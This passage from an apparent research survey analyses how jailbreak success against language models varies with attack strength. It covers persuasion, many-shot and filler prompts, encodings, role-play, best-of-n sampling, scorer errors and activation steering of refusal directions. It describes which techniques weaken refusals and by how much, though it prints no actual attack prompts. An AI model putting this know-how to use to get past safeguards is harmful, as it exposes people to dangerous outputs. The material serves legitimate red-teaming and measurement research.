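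Compliance could fall at higher intensity because the model recognizes the manipulation. Stronger pressure might make the attempt to persuade more obvious and the request more suspicious. The reasoning text in the 2026 experiment sometimes identified the tactic, including flattery. Yet flattery raised average compliance from 19% to 26%, so recognition didn't reverse the overall effect. In Jordan's study, none of the 5,400 replies that followed a larger request mentioned a persuasion tactic, even on models where the technique backfired. This is only weak evidence against recognition, because a model can refuse without giving its reason.

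The two effects can be combined in a simple model:

log-odds of success = a + b × s − c × r(s)

Here s is the strength of the appeal and r(s) is the chance that the model recognises it as manipulation. The constant a sets the starting level, b is the push towards compliance and c is the penalty for recognition. Success falls wherever recognition grows fast enough that c × r′(s) exceeds b, where r′(s) is the slope of r. Once recognition is almost certain, r levels off, and success would rise again unless the push also weakened. Competing objectives and recognition could therefore produce a fall followed by a rebound instead of an inverted U.

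A stronger appeal to fear or urgency will often contain more alarming words, and these could make a model start refusing again even if it doesn't recognize the manipulation. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) found that harm-related wording made eight models refuse more often. When the researchers changed the models' activations along a direction linked to this effect, a full dose moved the refusal rate further than a half dose in every model.

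Persuasion can also change what the user is asking for. Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, as requests for explanations of the same topics. Models then answered 263 of the rewritten requests on all four tries. If a stronger appeal also makes the request milder, the success rate may rise because the request is more acceptable.

### The minimal experiment

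A direct test would use one appeal, such as a claim of authority, written at five or more strengths, including none. People who hadn't seen the results would rank the versions by strength, so that the ranking didn't depend on how well each version worked. The harmful request would keep the same wording, and neutral text would make every prompt the same length. Each prompt would start a new conversation and receive one reply. Using several wordings at each strength would reduce the effect of incidental phrasing, which was large among Meincke and colleagues' controls.

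The experiment would also put every version of the appeal in front of matched harmless requests. If refusals returned only for harmful requests, the model would still be distinguishing between the two. If they increased for both, the model might be reacting to manipulation in general or only to the tone. Prompts that used the same emotional or alarming words without making an appeal would help separate these causes. Counting vague and off-topic replies separately from refusals would show whether a fall in harmful answers was due to refusals returning.

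The test would need more requests than many jailbreak studies use. By the unpaired formula, an observed fall from 50% to 40% reaches the usual significance threshold with about 190 requests at each strength. A study would need about 385 requests at each strength to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of that size. Using the same requests at every strength would probably reduce both numbers.

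## How scoring and counting can create or hide a peak

The same replies can produce an inverted U under one scoring rule and a rising curve under another. Ma and colleagues also ran their plain many-shot test on Qwen-2.5-7B, with the same 520 requests and three tries per request, and scored the replies in two ways. A keyword scorer counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and a model judge classified each reply as harmful or not.

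| Examples | Keyword scorer | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.4% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 39.0% | 3.1% |
| 16 | 43.7% | 7.1% |
| 32 | 46.0% | 8.9% |
| 64 | 42.3% | 10.6% |
| 128 | 34.6% | 11.0% |

The keyword curve peaks at 32 examples, and its fall between 32 and 128 is too large to be chance (z = 3.8). The judge's curve never falls, though it may be levelling off by the end.

Ma and colleagues read the replies and found that Qwen often wrote something harmless and loosely related to the request, which the keyword scorer counts as a successful jailbreak.

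The keyword curve reflects a real return of refusals at high doses. The share of requests with a refusal phrase in all three replies rose from 54% at 32 examples to 65% at 128. But those refusals seem mostly to have replaced harmless replies, because harmful answers did not become rarer. The inverted U therefore appears in the non-refusal rate but not in attack success.

A keyword scorer can also hide a curve's shape. In a test of defences on Llama-3.1-8B, Ma and colleagues broke up the words of the prompt in unusual ways. The keyword scorer gave success rates of 100% with 8, 64 and 128 examples, while the judge gave 6%, 52% and 52%. On GLM-4-9B, the keyword scorer gave a lower rate than the judge at 64 examples (28% against 36%), presumably because some harmful replies contained a phrase from its list.

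The two measures can also diverge in the other direction. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) lengthened the harmless text around 80 harmful requests to Mistral-7B. Non-refusal kept rising with length, but classifier-judged success fell from 58% to 54.5%. That drop is small enough to be chance, but a keyword scorer would not have detected even a large one.

### Errors that change with the dose

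All scorers make mistakes, but not all mistakes distort a curve's shape. In their study of jailbreak benchmarks, Nguyen and colleagues write the reported rate as

reported rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

TPR is the share of real successes that the scorer counts, and FPR is the share of failures that it counts as successes. If both stay the same at every dose and TPR is larger than FPR, the formula only shifts and shrinks the curve, so a peak becomes lower or flatter but stays at the same dose.

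Scoring errors can create a false peak only if the error rates vary with the dose. Suppose the true success rate is 10% at each of three doses, and the scorer catches every real success but wrongly counts 10%, 40% and 20% of the failures as successes. The reported rates would be 19%, 46% and 28%.

Jailbreaks make this likely because a larger dose often changes what a failed reply looks like. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate requests into less common languages. The success rate was 96.0% when measured by a keyword scorer and 2.7% when measured by a model that rated how useful the answers were. On one of the three target models, 31 of the 50 selected replies only translated the request back into English. If heavier obfuscation produced more replies like these, a curve based on keyword scoring would rise without any increase in harmful answers.

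Scoring by usefulness goes back to StrongREJECT, which Souly and colleagues designed to correct this kind of error. Its formula is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Souly and colleagues compared automatic scorers with human ratings of 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, the keyword scorer was too high by 0.48 on average and StrongREJECT by 0.01. The researchers also compared rankings of 17 jailbreaks by their effectiveness against GPT-3.5 Turbo. StrongREJECT's ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the human one. The keyword scorer's ranking had a correlation of −0.39, which means it tended to put less effective jailbreaks higher. Similar errors across doses could make a falling curve appear to rise.

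Better scorers have not removed the problem. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six current scorers on the same human-labelled replies. The best, JADES, splits each request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of 400 replies, compared with 89.5% for StrongREJECT. A second set contained no outright refusals, only replies whose success was harder to judge. In that set, people had labelled as failures about 35% of the replies that the JailbreakBench scorer counted as successes.

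*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is much more pessimistic about model judges. It compares four of them with 6,642 human labels and finds that their accuracy is often close to chance. However, people labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful. This left out the easy refusals, so the low accuracy describes the doubtful cases, not a typical mixture of replies. More importantly for a dose-response curve, the judges' accuracy varied with the attack, the target model and the subject of the request, so a judge that people have checked at one dose may be less accurate at another.

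### What repeated tries do to a peak

If each try at a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. This chance rises with both p and n, so the best dose for a single request is the same for any number of tries. The height of the peak can change a great deal, as in this invented example.

| Dose | 1 try | 5 tries | 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
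| Low | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| Medium | 40% | 92% | 100% |
| High | 20% | 67% | 99% |

Success falls by 20 percentage points from the medium to the high dose with one try per request, by 25 points with five tries, and by only 1 point with twenty. A few tries can therefore make a peak easier to see, while many can hide it. With 100 requests and twenty tries each, the high dose would succeed on about one fewer request than the medium dose.

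Repeated tries can hide the rising side too. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B with no jailbreak. With one try each, none succeeded under any of their three scorers. With 100 tries each, success was 100% by the keyword scorer, 80% by a trained classifier and 50% by the usefulness rating. By one researcher's informal reading, it was about 42%. A keyword-scored study that allowed 100 tries per dose would have started at 100%, so no ingredient could have raised the rate.

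False positives also accumulate over repeated tries. If a scorer wrongly passes 1% of failed replies and its errors are independent, Nguyen and colleagues calculate that 50 tries will produce a false success on 39.5% of requests where every reply fails. Even JADES wrongly passed 5.8% of failures in Mu's first test, which by the same arithmetic would produce a false success on 45% of such requests after ten tries. Real errors probably cluster on certain requests, which would lower these percentages. Still, *A Coin Flip for Safety* finds that attacks based on many tries gain disproportionately from the judges' false positives.

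### Requests that differ in difficulty

Across a set of requests, the number of tries can change which dose looks best. Suppose one dose gives every request a 10% chance of success on each try, and another always works on a fifth of the requests and never on the rest. With one try, the second dose has the higher success rate, 20% to 10%. With 15 tries, the first reaches 79% while the second stays at 20%.

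Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. The attack with the lower success rate on one try had the higher success rate after 15 tries. Nobody seems to have checked whether a reversal like this has moved the peak of a published dose-response curve.

Converting a best-of-n rate to a single-try rate also requires knowing how much the chance of success varies between requests. A 65% success rate after ten tries could mean a 10% chance per try on every request, or certain success on 65% of requests and none on the others.

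Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, show how much averaging can change a curve. On each of 159 harmful requests, the chance that every try fails shrank exponentially with the number of tries, as the formula predicts. The average over all the requests improved far more slowly. For most models it followed a power law,

average failure rate ≈ C × n^(−b)

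where C and b are constants. The easy requests succeed early, and the average then depends on a small group with very low success probabilities. No single request follows the power law.

Feng and colleagues use this regularity to predict results for 1,000 tries per request from only 100. They assume success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and estimate its shape from the 100 tries. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

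The assumption doesn't hold for every attack. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports success probabilities that fell into two clusters and that no single beta distribution could describe. Some requests succeeded on nearly every try, others succeeded rarely, and a large share never succeeded in 100 tries.

Researchers also disagree about what happens with very many tries. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) found that adding attack text can make the average failure rate fall exponentially instead of following a slower power law. This happened in a small Llama model but not in a stronger OpenAI model. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes that there is a clean power law, because the exponent drifts as the number of tries grows, and argues that the exponential phase may come from the limited number of test requests. Any finite set has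 a hardest request, and once attacks on the others have succeeded, the average follows that one. Biroli's evidence comes from five small open models, mostly with random noise added to the model's internal representation of the prompt. If the argument is right, a curve can change shape because the test set is finite, with no change in how the model refuses.

### How averaging can blur or invent a peak

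The same problem arises when the horizontal axis is the dose. Requests probably differ in how much of an ingredient it takes to get past refusal, and in how much can be added before the model can no longer follow the question. Suppose a third of the requests succeed only at dose 2, a third only at dose 3 and a third only at dose 4. Every request has a sharp peak, but the average success rate is 33% at all three doses. Someone who looked only at the average could mistake these peaks for a broad plateau.

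Averaging across requests can also produce an inverted U when no single request has one. The next table gives invented success rates for two equally large groups of requests. The model refuses requests in the first group when they are asked plainly, and adding the ingredient raises their success rate. The model already answers requests in the second group, and adding the ingredient only makes the answers worse.

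| Dose | Refused when plain | Answered when plain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90% | 45% |
| 1 | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| 2 | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| 3 | 70% | 0% | 35% |

The first group's curve rises and levels off, the second group's only falls, and the average peaks at dose 1. Real test sets mix requests like these. About a quarter of the requests in HarmBench concern copyright, and Ma and colleagues note that most models comply with them. A disguise could also easily keep a model from reproducing a text exactly. Plotting separate curves for the requests that a model refuses when asked plainly and for those it answers would expose such a false peak.

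The most direct evidence of a peak is the number of individual requests that fail at a low dose, succeed at a middle one and fail again at a high one. One try per dose is not enough, because a request with a constant 50% chance of success would show this pattern across three doses one time in eight. Repeating each request at each dose and comparing its success rates avoids the problem, as long as the study reports those rates and not just whether any try worked.

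### Peaks that come from a budget

A peak can also come from what the researchers hold fixed. Shah and colleagues asked how long the added text should be for an attacker who can process only a limited number of tokens. The number of tries is then

tries = budget / (prompt length + added length)

so longer text means fewer tries. In an invented case, take a budget of 10,000 tokens and a prompt of 100.

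| Added tokens | Success per try | Tries | Success within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 | 63% |
| 900 | 20% | 10 | 89% |
| 9,900 | 40% | 1 | 40% |

Success per try rises throughout, yet success within the budget has a clear peak. The fall comes entirely from the loss of tries.

Shah and colleagues found peaks like this at every budget they examined. The best length rose from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens when the budget rose from 10,000 to 50,000. The model was the same, so the shift can't reflect a change in how it refuses. A larger budget probably favours longer prompts because some requests almost never succeed in a short prompt, and extra tries soon stop helping with them.

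The peak's location also depends on which costs are included. Shah and colleagues left out the cost of generating the added text, reasoning that a small, cheap model could do it in advance. Including that cost would favour shorter text. A curve adjusted for cost helps estimate what an attacker can afford, but only the success rate per try is relevant to how models refuse.

### Testing for a change of direction

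Even with good scores and a fixed number of tries, a common statistical test can find an inverted U that isn't there. Researchers often fit a quadratic curve,

y = a + bx + cx²

where x is the dose and y is the success rate, and treat a significantly negative c as proof of a peak. But a negative c only shows that the curve bends downwards. A curve that rises quickly and then levels off bends downwards too, and a parabola has no way to stay level, so the fitted curve must eventually turn.

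Fitting a quadratic to six invented success rates shows the error.

| Dose | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 10% | 50% | 65% | 70% | 72% | 73% |
| Fitted quadratic | 14% | 43% | 63% | 74% | 76% | 70% |

The data rise at every step, but the fitted quadratic curve peaks just before dose 5 and then falls, and its squared term is statistically significant (t = −4.3, p ≈ 0.02). Simonsohn (2025) explains in *Bending Over Backwards* that the steep early rise causes this false fall. The curve has to climb fast to fit the low doses, and its fixed shape then forces it down at the high ones.

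Simonsohn's example is a survey study that reported an inverted-U relationship between workers' use of AI and their creativity. The squared term was significant, but a test for an actual fall in creativity found no good evidence of one (p = 0.81). When Simonsohn dropped the workers who used AI least, the quadratic no longer turned down among those who used it most.

The two-lines test, which Simonsohn (2017) proposed in *Two-lines* as a replacement for fitting a quadratic, splits the doses into a low and a high range and fits a separate straight line to each. An inverted U requires a positive slope in the low range and a negative slope in the high range, each statistically significant on its own. Each line estimates only the average slope over its range, so it doesn't have to match the true curve. The lines also don't have to meet, because forcing them to would let the data on one side influence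 the slope on the other.

The difficult part is choosing where to split the data. According to its documentation, the *twolines* software first fits a smooth curve and finds its highest interior point. It then moves the split to give more data to the line with the weaker evidence, a step Simonsohn calls "Robin Hood". In simulations in the 2018 paper *Two Lines*, this procedure detected real U-shapes more often than the other splitting methods tested.

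Jailbreak data need robust standard errors, which don't assume the same noise everywhere, because a success rate near 50% is noisier than one near 0% or 100%. Simonsohn recommended them after Yair Heller found a case where uneven noise made the test give false positives about 20% of the time. The standard errors should also account for the same requests appearing at every dose.

The larger obstacle is that most jailbreak curves have very few doses. The many-shot results on Llama-3.1-8B include only one dose beyond the peak, so there the test would amount to comparing two success rates. The test also covers only a single change of direction, so it poorly summarizes curves that fall and then rebound. And it can't correct the scoring, so a peak in non-refusal alone, like Qwen-2.5-7B's, could still pass.

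### A checklist for a claimed peak

- The score counts harmful answers that a person could use, and the study reports refusals and off-topic replies separately at each dose.
- People have checked the scorer on replies from low, middle and high doses.
- Every dose has the same requests and the same number of tries, and the study gives success rates for a single try.
- A token or cost limit doesn't reduce the number of tries as the dose grows.
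- At least two doses lie beyond the peak, and the fall across them is statistically significant without the help of a quadratic.
- The fall also appears among the requests that the model refuses when asked plainly, and preferably within individual requests.
- The peak recurs on new requests, at a dose chosen before anyone saw the results.

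## Which explanation fits which curve

Several explanations can fit the same peak. They are easier to tell apart when researchers also vary something other than the dose, such as the model or the position of the request, because each explanation then predicts a different change in the curve.

Attention dilution, distribution shift and competing objectives mainly explain why success rises with dose. Two other explanations address why it falls at large doses. One is failure to comprehend, in which the model can no longer follow the request or answer it well. The other is recognition of familiar attacks, in which the prompt becomes so similar to the jailbreaks in safety training that the model refuses again.

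### What each explanation predicts

| Change | Attention dilution | Distribution shift | Competing objectives | Failure to comprehend | Recognition of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model becomes more capable | Both sides move to higher doses if attention to harmful words improves | Peak comes later and may be higher | No clear prediction | Fall starts later | Fall starts earlier |
| Harmless filler replaces harmful examples | No change | Rise grows if training covered only harmful examples | Rise shrinks, and vanishes with meaningless text | No change | Fall disappears |
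| The request moves nearer the answer | Both sides start later if attention weakens with distance | No change | Depends on where the instructions to comply are | Fall starts later | No change |
| Safety training covers the attack | Rise stays, unless training strengthens attention to harmful words | Rise disappears at the doses covered | Rise gets weaker | No change | Fall appears at the doses covered |
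| Instructions to comply disappear | No change | No change | Rise disappears | No change | Fall starts later if the instructions gave the attack away |

The two explanations of a fall differ most clearly in how a model's capability should affect it. In a stronger model, the fall should start at a higher dose if it happens because the model fails to understand heavy disguises, and at a lower dose if it happens because the model spots the attack. Under distribution shift, the peak should come at a higher dose because a stronger model understands more kinds of input, unless developers extend safety training to cover them too. Competing objectives gives no clear prediction, since a stronger model may follow both the user's instructions and its safety training more closely.

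Attention dilution makes a more exact prediction. Under the softmax formula, if the score of the harmful words rises by 1, it takes about 2.7 times as much text to reduce their share of attention to the same level. In the earlier example, the jailbreak worked between about 1,800 and 19,900 tokens. With the higher score, that range would move to about 4,900 to 54,000 tokens. Both sides of the curve would move by the same factor, so if changing the model moved only one side, that would be evidence against dilution as the sole cause.

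### Changing one thing at a time

Obfuscation provides the best evidence on capability. A second layer of encoding raised jailbreak success only on GPT-4o, the only one of the four models that could still decode the result. We would expect this if heavily encoded prompts fail because the model can't understand them. For role-play and persuasion, nobody seems to have compared the falling side of the curve across weaker and stronger models.

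When Kim and colleagues replaced a role-play instruction, which told the model to comply, with a plain one, the early peak on Llama-3.1-70B disappeared, but jailbreak success still jumped at 128,000 tokens. Competing objectives can therefore explain the early rise but not the later one. Dilution alone can explain the later rise but not why the early one disappeared, because it predicts an early rise with either instruction.

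Harmless filler worked at least as well as harmful examples on the Llama models, which fits the dilution explanation. But Llama-3.1-8B became vulnerable to harmless examples only after safety training, which distribution shift explains better. This comparison isn't decisive, because a model without safety training has little tendency to refuse, so there is little for filler to dilute.

After Ackerman and Panickssery trained the model, the slope of its many-shot curve reversed on one set of questions. Distribution shift alone would only flatten the curve, so the reversal suggests that the model had learned to treat additional examples as a stronger sign of an attack.

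Nobody seems to have tested a harmful request at different positions in a long jailbreak prompt while keeping everything else fixed. *Which Words a Model Fears* offers a partial substitute. It inserted one unrelated harm-related word into 321 harmful requests, which Qwen3.5-4B refused 39% of the time on average. The refusal rate rose by 32 percentage points when the word came at the start, 18 in the middle and 30 at the end. This dip in the middle doesn't fit the explanation that attention simply weakens with distance, which predicts that the effect would grow steadily towards the end. But these were single requests, and distance may matter more over thousands of tokens.

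In the same experiments, appending certain single words lowered refusal of harmful requests by 19 points compared with neutral words of matched length. Dilution can't explain this difference, because the length didn't change. The researchers also hand-picked 24 words that hinted at a legitimate purpose, such as education or official permission, but no group of these words clearly lowered refusal. This result counts somewhat against competing objectives, although a single word is a very weak reason to comply.

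### Explanations against cases

The table compares the explanations with each case. On a rising side, failure to comprehend means the model no longer detects the harm. A dash means the explanation makes no prediction for that side.

| Case | Attention dilution | Distribution shift | Competing objectives | Failure to comprehend | Recognition of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered encodings, rise | No test | Support | No test | Conflict | – |
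| Layered encodings, fall | No test | – | – | Support | No test |
| Harmful examples, rise | Mixed | Support | Mixed | No test | – |
| Harmful examples, fall | Conflict | – | – | Conflict | Support |
| Filler with role-play, early rise | Conflict | Support | Support | No test | – |
| Filler with role-play, fall | Conflict | – | No test | Mixed | No test |
| Filler, rise near the length limit | Mixed | No test | Conflict | No test | – |
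| Long unrelated reasoning, rise | Support | No test | No test | No test | – |
| Role-play components, rise | No test | No test | Support | Conflict | – |
| Role-play components, fall | No test | – | – | Support | Conflict |
| Nested stories, rise and fall | No test | No test | No test | No test | No test |
| Persuasion, rise | Conflict | No test | Support | No test | – |

Some of the support is weak. The one mark for recognition depends on Meta having trained Llama-3.1-8B on similar prompts, which is unconfirmed. Dilution's mark for long reasoning is based on the weaker refusal signal in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, not on compliance rates. The fall for role-play components appeared in only two Qwen models.

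The conflict between dilution and persuasion is more solid, because Meincke and colleagues' control prompts were about as long as the persuasive ones.

Nested stories have no marks because the published curve doesn't separate refusals from confused replies, and the accompanying attention measurements don't vary the nesting depth.

### A rise and a fall can have different causes

In the two-factor model, a jailbreak's success rate can fall because the answers get worse, regardless of what made refusals rarer. Evidence that distribution shift lets encoded requests escape refusal therefore doesn't explain why six layers of encoding work less well than three.

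The curves also fall for different reasons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to decode heavily encoded requests, Llama-3.1-8B went back to refusing, and the Qwen models gave vaguer replies to role-play prompts. Better comprehension should remove the fall in Claude's curve, but it wouldn't remove a fall caused by a model refusing again.

It would be simpler if one cause produced both sides, and this can happen. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, studied activation steering, in which researchers add a multiple of a direction to a model's activations:

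h′ = h + α × v

Here h is the list of activations, v is the direction and α is the steering strength. In their simplified model, the probability of a next word z becomes

p(z, α) = p(z) × e^(α × M(z)) / (sum of p(y) × e^(α × M(y)) over all words y)

where p(z) is the probability without steering. M(z) measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much likelier the word is in texts that express the target concept than in the texts used for comparison. A word's probability grows while its M is above the current average, weighted by probability. That average increases with α, so most words peak and then decline. Only the words with the highest M keep rising, and those with the lowest keep falling.

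An invented example has three possible openings to a reply, with M equal to 0, 1 and 2.

| Steering strength | Helpful opening | Mild refusal | Flat refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 74% | 20% | 6% |
| 2 | 43% | 32% | 26% |
| 3 | 13% | 27% | 60% |
| 4 | 3% | 14% | 84% |

The mild refusal peaks at strength 2, but mild and flat refusals together rise from 10% to 97%. Taimeskhanov and colleagues likewise find that the probability of the whole target concept rises along an S-shaped curve, and they report that tests on eleven language models support their predictions. A single cause has produced a peak, but only in one wording of refusal, so a keyword scorer that missed the flat refusals would wrongly show a peak in refusal overall.

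Attention dilution could also produce both the rise and the fall in an attack-success curve, but nobody has tested whether the two shift together when the model changes.

### Steering the refusal signal directly

Changing a prompt's wording or length alters many things at once. Steering changes the refusal signal more directly, so it shows how refusal varies with that signal's strength.

*Which Words a Model Fears* reports the broadest test, covering eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. The researchers measured how harm-related words shifted the activations just before the answer, then added or subtracted multiples of the average shift. Adding 1.5 times the average shift raised the refusal rate by 4 to 39 percentage points. Subtracting the same amount on prompts with an inserted harm-related word lowered it by 9 to 28 points. Shifts of the same size in random directions changed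 the refusal rate by at most 2 points.

In every model, the estimated probability that refusal changed monotonically with dose was at least 99%. Most models were tested at only a half dose and a full dose in each direction, which is too few to rule out a reversal at higher doses. In Qwen3.5-4B, refusal of harmless requests kept falling as the researchers increased the subtracted amount to six times the dose in their main test, and the model followed ordinary instructions as well as before.

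*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports a less regular pattern. The researchers built a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful, incomplete and impossible requests. The model had mishandled half of the harmful test requests and half of the harmless ones, so both refusal rates started at 50%.

On Gemma-2-9B, the weakest steering raised refusal of harmful requests to between 89% and 97%, depending on the direction, but lowered refusal of harmless ones to between 20% and 29%. At the strongest setting, the model refused nearly everything, so refusal of harmless requests fell before it rose. A model often does better on a second run with requests it got wrong the first time, which could produce the early improvement without any steering. That is probably not the whole explanation, because a second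 set of directions at their weakest setting left refusal of harmless requests between 44% and 52%.

Joad and colleagues describe the effect of this second set as monotonic, but their results for a Llama model include clear exceptions. With one direction, the model refused 97% of harmful requests at the weakest setting but 77% at the strongest (z = −4.4), while its refusal of harmless requests stayed at 95% or above. Broken output doesn't readily explain the fall, since it should have affected both kinds of request. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, Peng, Rong and colleagues (2026) also found that steering along some concepts first lowered an internal refusal score and then raised it, though they measured this score rather than the model's replies.

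Strong enough steering makes a model's output incoherent. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes steering Qwen3.5-27B towards harmful behaviour on 313 requests. At strength 1, every reply was coherent and only one was harmful. Only 20% of replies were coherent at strength 3, and only 1% at strength 5. Coherent harmful replies were therefore rare at both ends, as in the two-factor model, because few replies were harmful at strength 1 and few were coherent at strength 5. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) reports a similar limit for behaviours other than refusal. Performance improved steadily over a range of strengths and got worse beyond it.

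Refusal therefore usually rises and falls with the signal over moderate doses. If an ingredient only weakened this signal, the jailbreak's success rate should rise with the dose and then level off, until the model stopped making sense. When refusals return at a high dose, either something has strengthened the signal again or another process is producing them.

### One threshold or several

The simplest reading of the steering results is that a model refuses when its refusal signal exceeds a threshold. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) supports a version of this. In a small Qwen model, the opening of a refusal had to outcompete other openings, so refusal did not simply increase in proportion to the signal. The test used questions the model got wrong, not harmful requests.

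Refusal rates change gradually with steering, which at first seems to count against a threshold. But requests differ in how strong a signal they produce, so a gradual increase in steering pushes them past the threshold one after another. The threshold must also be soft for individual requests, because models refuse some of them in only about half of repeated tries. A suitable formula is

P(refusal) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (s − t)))

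where s is the signal, t is the threshold and k sets how sharp it is. A gradual build-up inside the model fits this too. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) traced refusal through successive layers on open-ended questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and found that it grew gradually in all three subjects.

Llama-3.1-70B's curve is harder to explain with a single threshold. Success rose, fell and rose again as filler increased, but a signal that only weakens can cross a threshold just once. One threshold could still be enough if the signal itself fell, rose and fell again, perhaps because the role-play instruction lost influence in the middle of the range. Measuring the signal at each filler length would settle the question. If the signal kept weakening while refusals returned, the explanation would need a second threshold or a separate reason for the model to refuse.

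### At the request or at the start of the answer

In role-play jailbreaks, the model's harm signal is still present at the request but weakens where the answer begins. Chowdhury and colleagues found a similar pattern with wrappers generated by an automated method, so it isn't limited to the four wrappers they wrote by hand.

*Which Words a Model Fears* supports the same conclusion. At a harm-related word itself, the change in activations was mostly specific to that word and barely predicted refusal (correlation about 0.2). Just before the answer, different harm-related words shifted the activations in similar directions, and the size of the shift correlated with the change in refusal (0.65).

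Measurements of how the shift forms in Qwen3.5-4B count against the simplest version of attention dilution. The last tokens before the answer attended no more to a harm-related word than to a neutral one. Direct attention from those tokens to the word contributed only 1% of the shift, while later modules that process each token separately contributed 73%. Refusal therefore didn't depend on the last tokens attending directly to the harm-related word. Dilution could still interfere earlier, when intermediate tokens pick up information about the harm and pass it on. The measurements cover one model and single appended words, so long prompts may work differently.

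The start of the answer may also just be a convenient place to intervene. Everything the model writes depends on the activations there, so changing them could alter refusal even if the decision came earlier. The difference between the two correlations partly answers this objection, because it comes from comparing positions without steering. The activations at the word don't yet clearly indicate what the model will do.

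The start of the answer may be the most important point for refusal in a short reply, but reasoning or decoding gives a model more chances to refuse or comply. Writing out a decoded request can bring refusal back, and some reasoning models stop tending toward refusal in the last few tokens before they answer.

### One signal or many

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested whether different jailbreaks succeed through the same internal features. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They then trained classifiers, called probes, that used the activations at the prompt's last token to predict whether an attack would succeed.

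A linear probe uses one direction to separate successes from failures. Kirch and colleagues compared it with two non-linear probes, a small neural network and a transformer, which can detect combinations of features that no single direction captures. On attack types they were trained on, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three of the models and at least 70% accurate for the other two. Guessing would be 50% accurate.

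The probes transferred poorly to new attacks. Kirch and colleagues left each of the ten most successful attacks out of training in turn, then tested the probes on it. The linear probe's average accuracy ranged from 41% on Qwen2.5-7B to 79% on Ministral-8B, which had no explicit safety training. The neural network probe's average ranged from 51% to 74%, so it was no better overall at finding features that jailbreaks share. In a 2024 version of the study by Kirch, Field and Casper, which used only Gemma-7B, the linear probe averaged 64% and the neural network 59%.

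To test causation, Kirch and colleagues shifted the models' activations towards the patterns that each probe linked to success or failure. They used 100 plainly worded harmful requests and chose shift strengths that preserved the models' general knowledge. Without any shift, the models complied with 21.0% of the requests on average.

| Probe guiding the change | Compliance, shifted towards success | Compliance, shifted towards failure |
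|---|---|---|
| Linear | 27.8% | 15.2% |
| Transformer | 24.4% | 12.8% |
| Small neural network | 41.0% | 4.8% |

The neural network had by far the largest effect in both directions. The strongest ordinary jailbreak on each model still did better, averaging 49.4%. Kirch and colleagues conclude that the features behind jailbreak success are non-linear, but the transformer probe is also non-linear and raised compliance no more than the linear one. The changes guided by the neural network also adapted to each prompt and had more settings to choose from, so some of their advantage may come from better optimisation.

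Kirch and colleagues find that features easily read from one attack often fail to predict whether another will succeed, though they acknowledge that jailbreaks might share features their probes can't detect. The finding counts against a single explanation for the rising side of every curve, and fits the different signs for encoding, filler and role-play.

Refusal itself can also work through more than one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models by optimisation. They found cones, regions in which every direction controls refusal:

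r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0 and at least one above 0

Here the b's are directions at right angles to each other and the λ's are their weights. Right angles don't guarantee independence, because changing one direction can affect another in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore used a stricter test and still found several independent directions. They counted only directions along which refusal changes monotonically with steering, so their results aren't separate evidence that it does.

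The evidence for a single signal comes from *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026). In two small models, steering along one direction was enough to cause or suppress refusals that come from safety training. Steering along up to five directions at once improved control very little. Several different directions each worked about equally well on their own, so the result is also compatible with a cone.

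Joad and colleagues got a different result from Wang and colleagues when they erased directions. On Gemma-2-9B, erasing the direction for any one kind of refusal reversed at most 14% of refusals across a mixed set of requests, while erasing a direction built from all 11 kinds reversed 81%. The mixed set included incomplete and impossible requests as well as harmful ones, which may explain part of the disagreement.

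These findings are compatible if different prompts affect refusal through different mechanisms that act on a partly shared signal. Joad and colleagues found internal features common to all 11 kinds of refusal, plus others specific to a topic or style. Steering along any of the 11 directions had largely the same effect on how often the model refused, but the choice of direction changed how it refused, for example whether it objected on moral grounds or said the task was impossible.

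Changing the shared signal in Qwen3.5-4B affected more than whether replies began with a refusal phrase. *Which Words a Model Fears* also measured the share of replies that gave substantive help, which rose by 7 percentage points when the signal was weakened and fell by 8 when it was strengthened.

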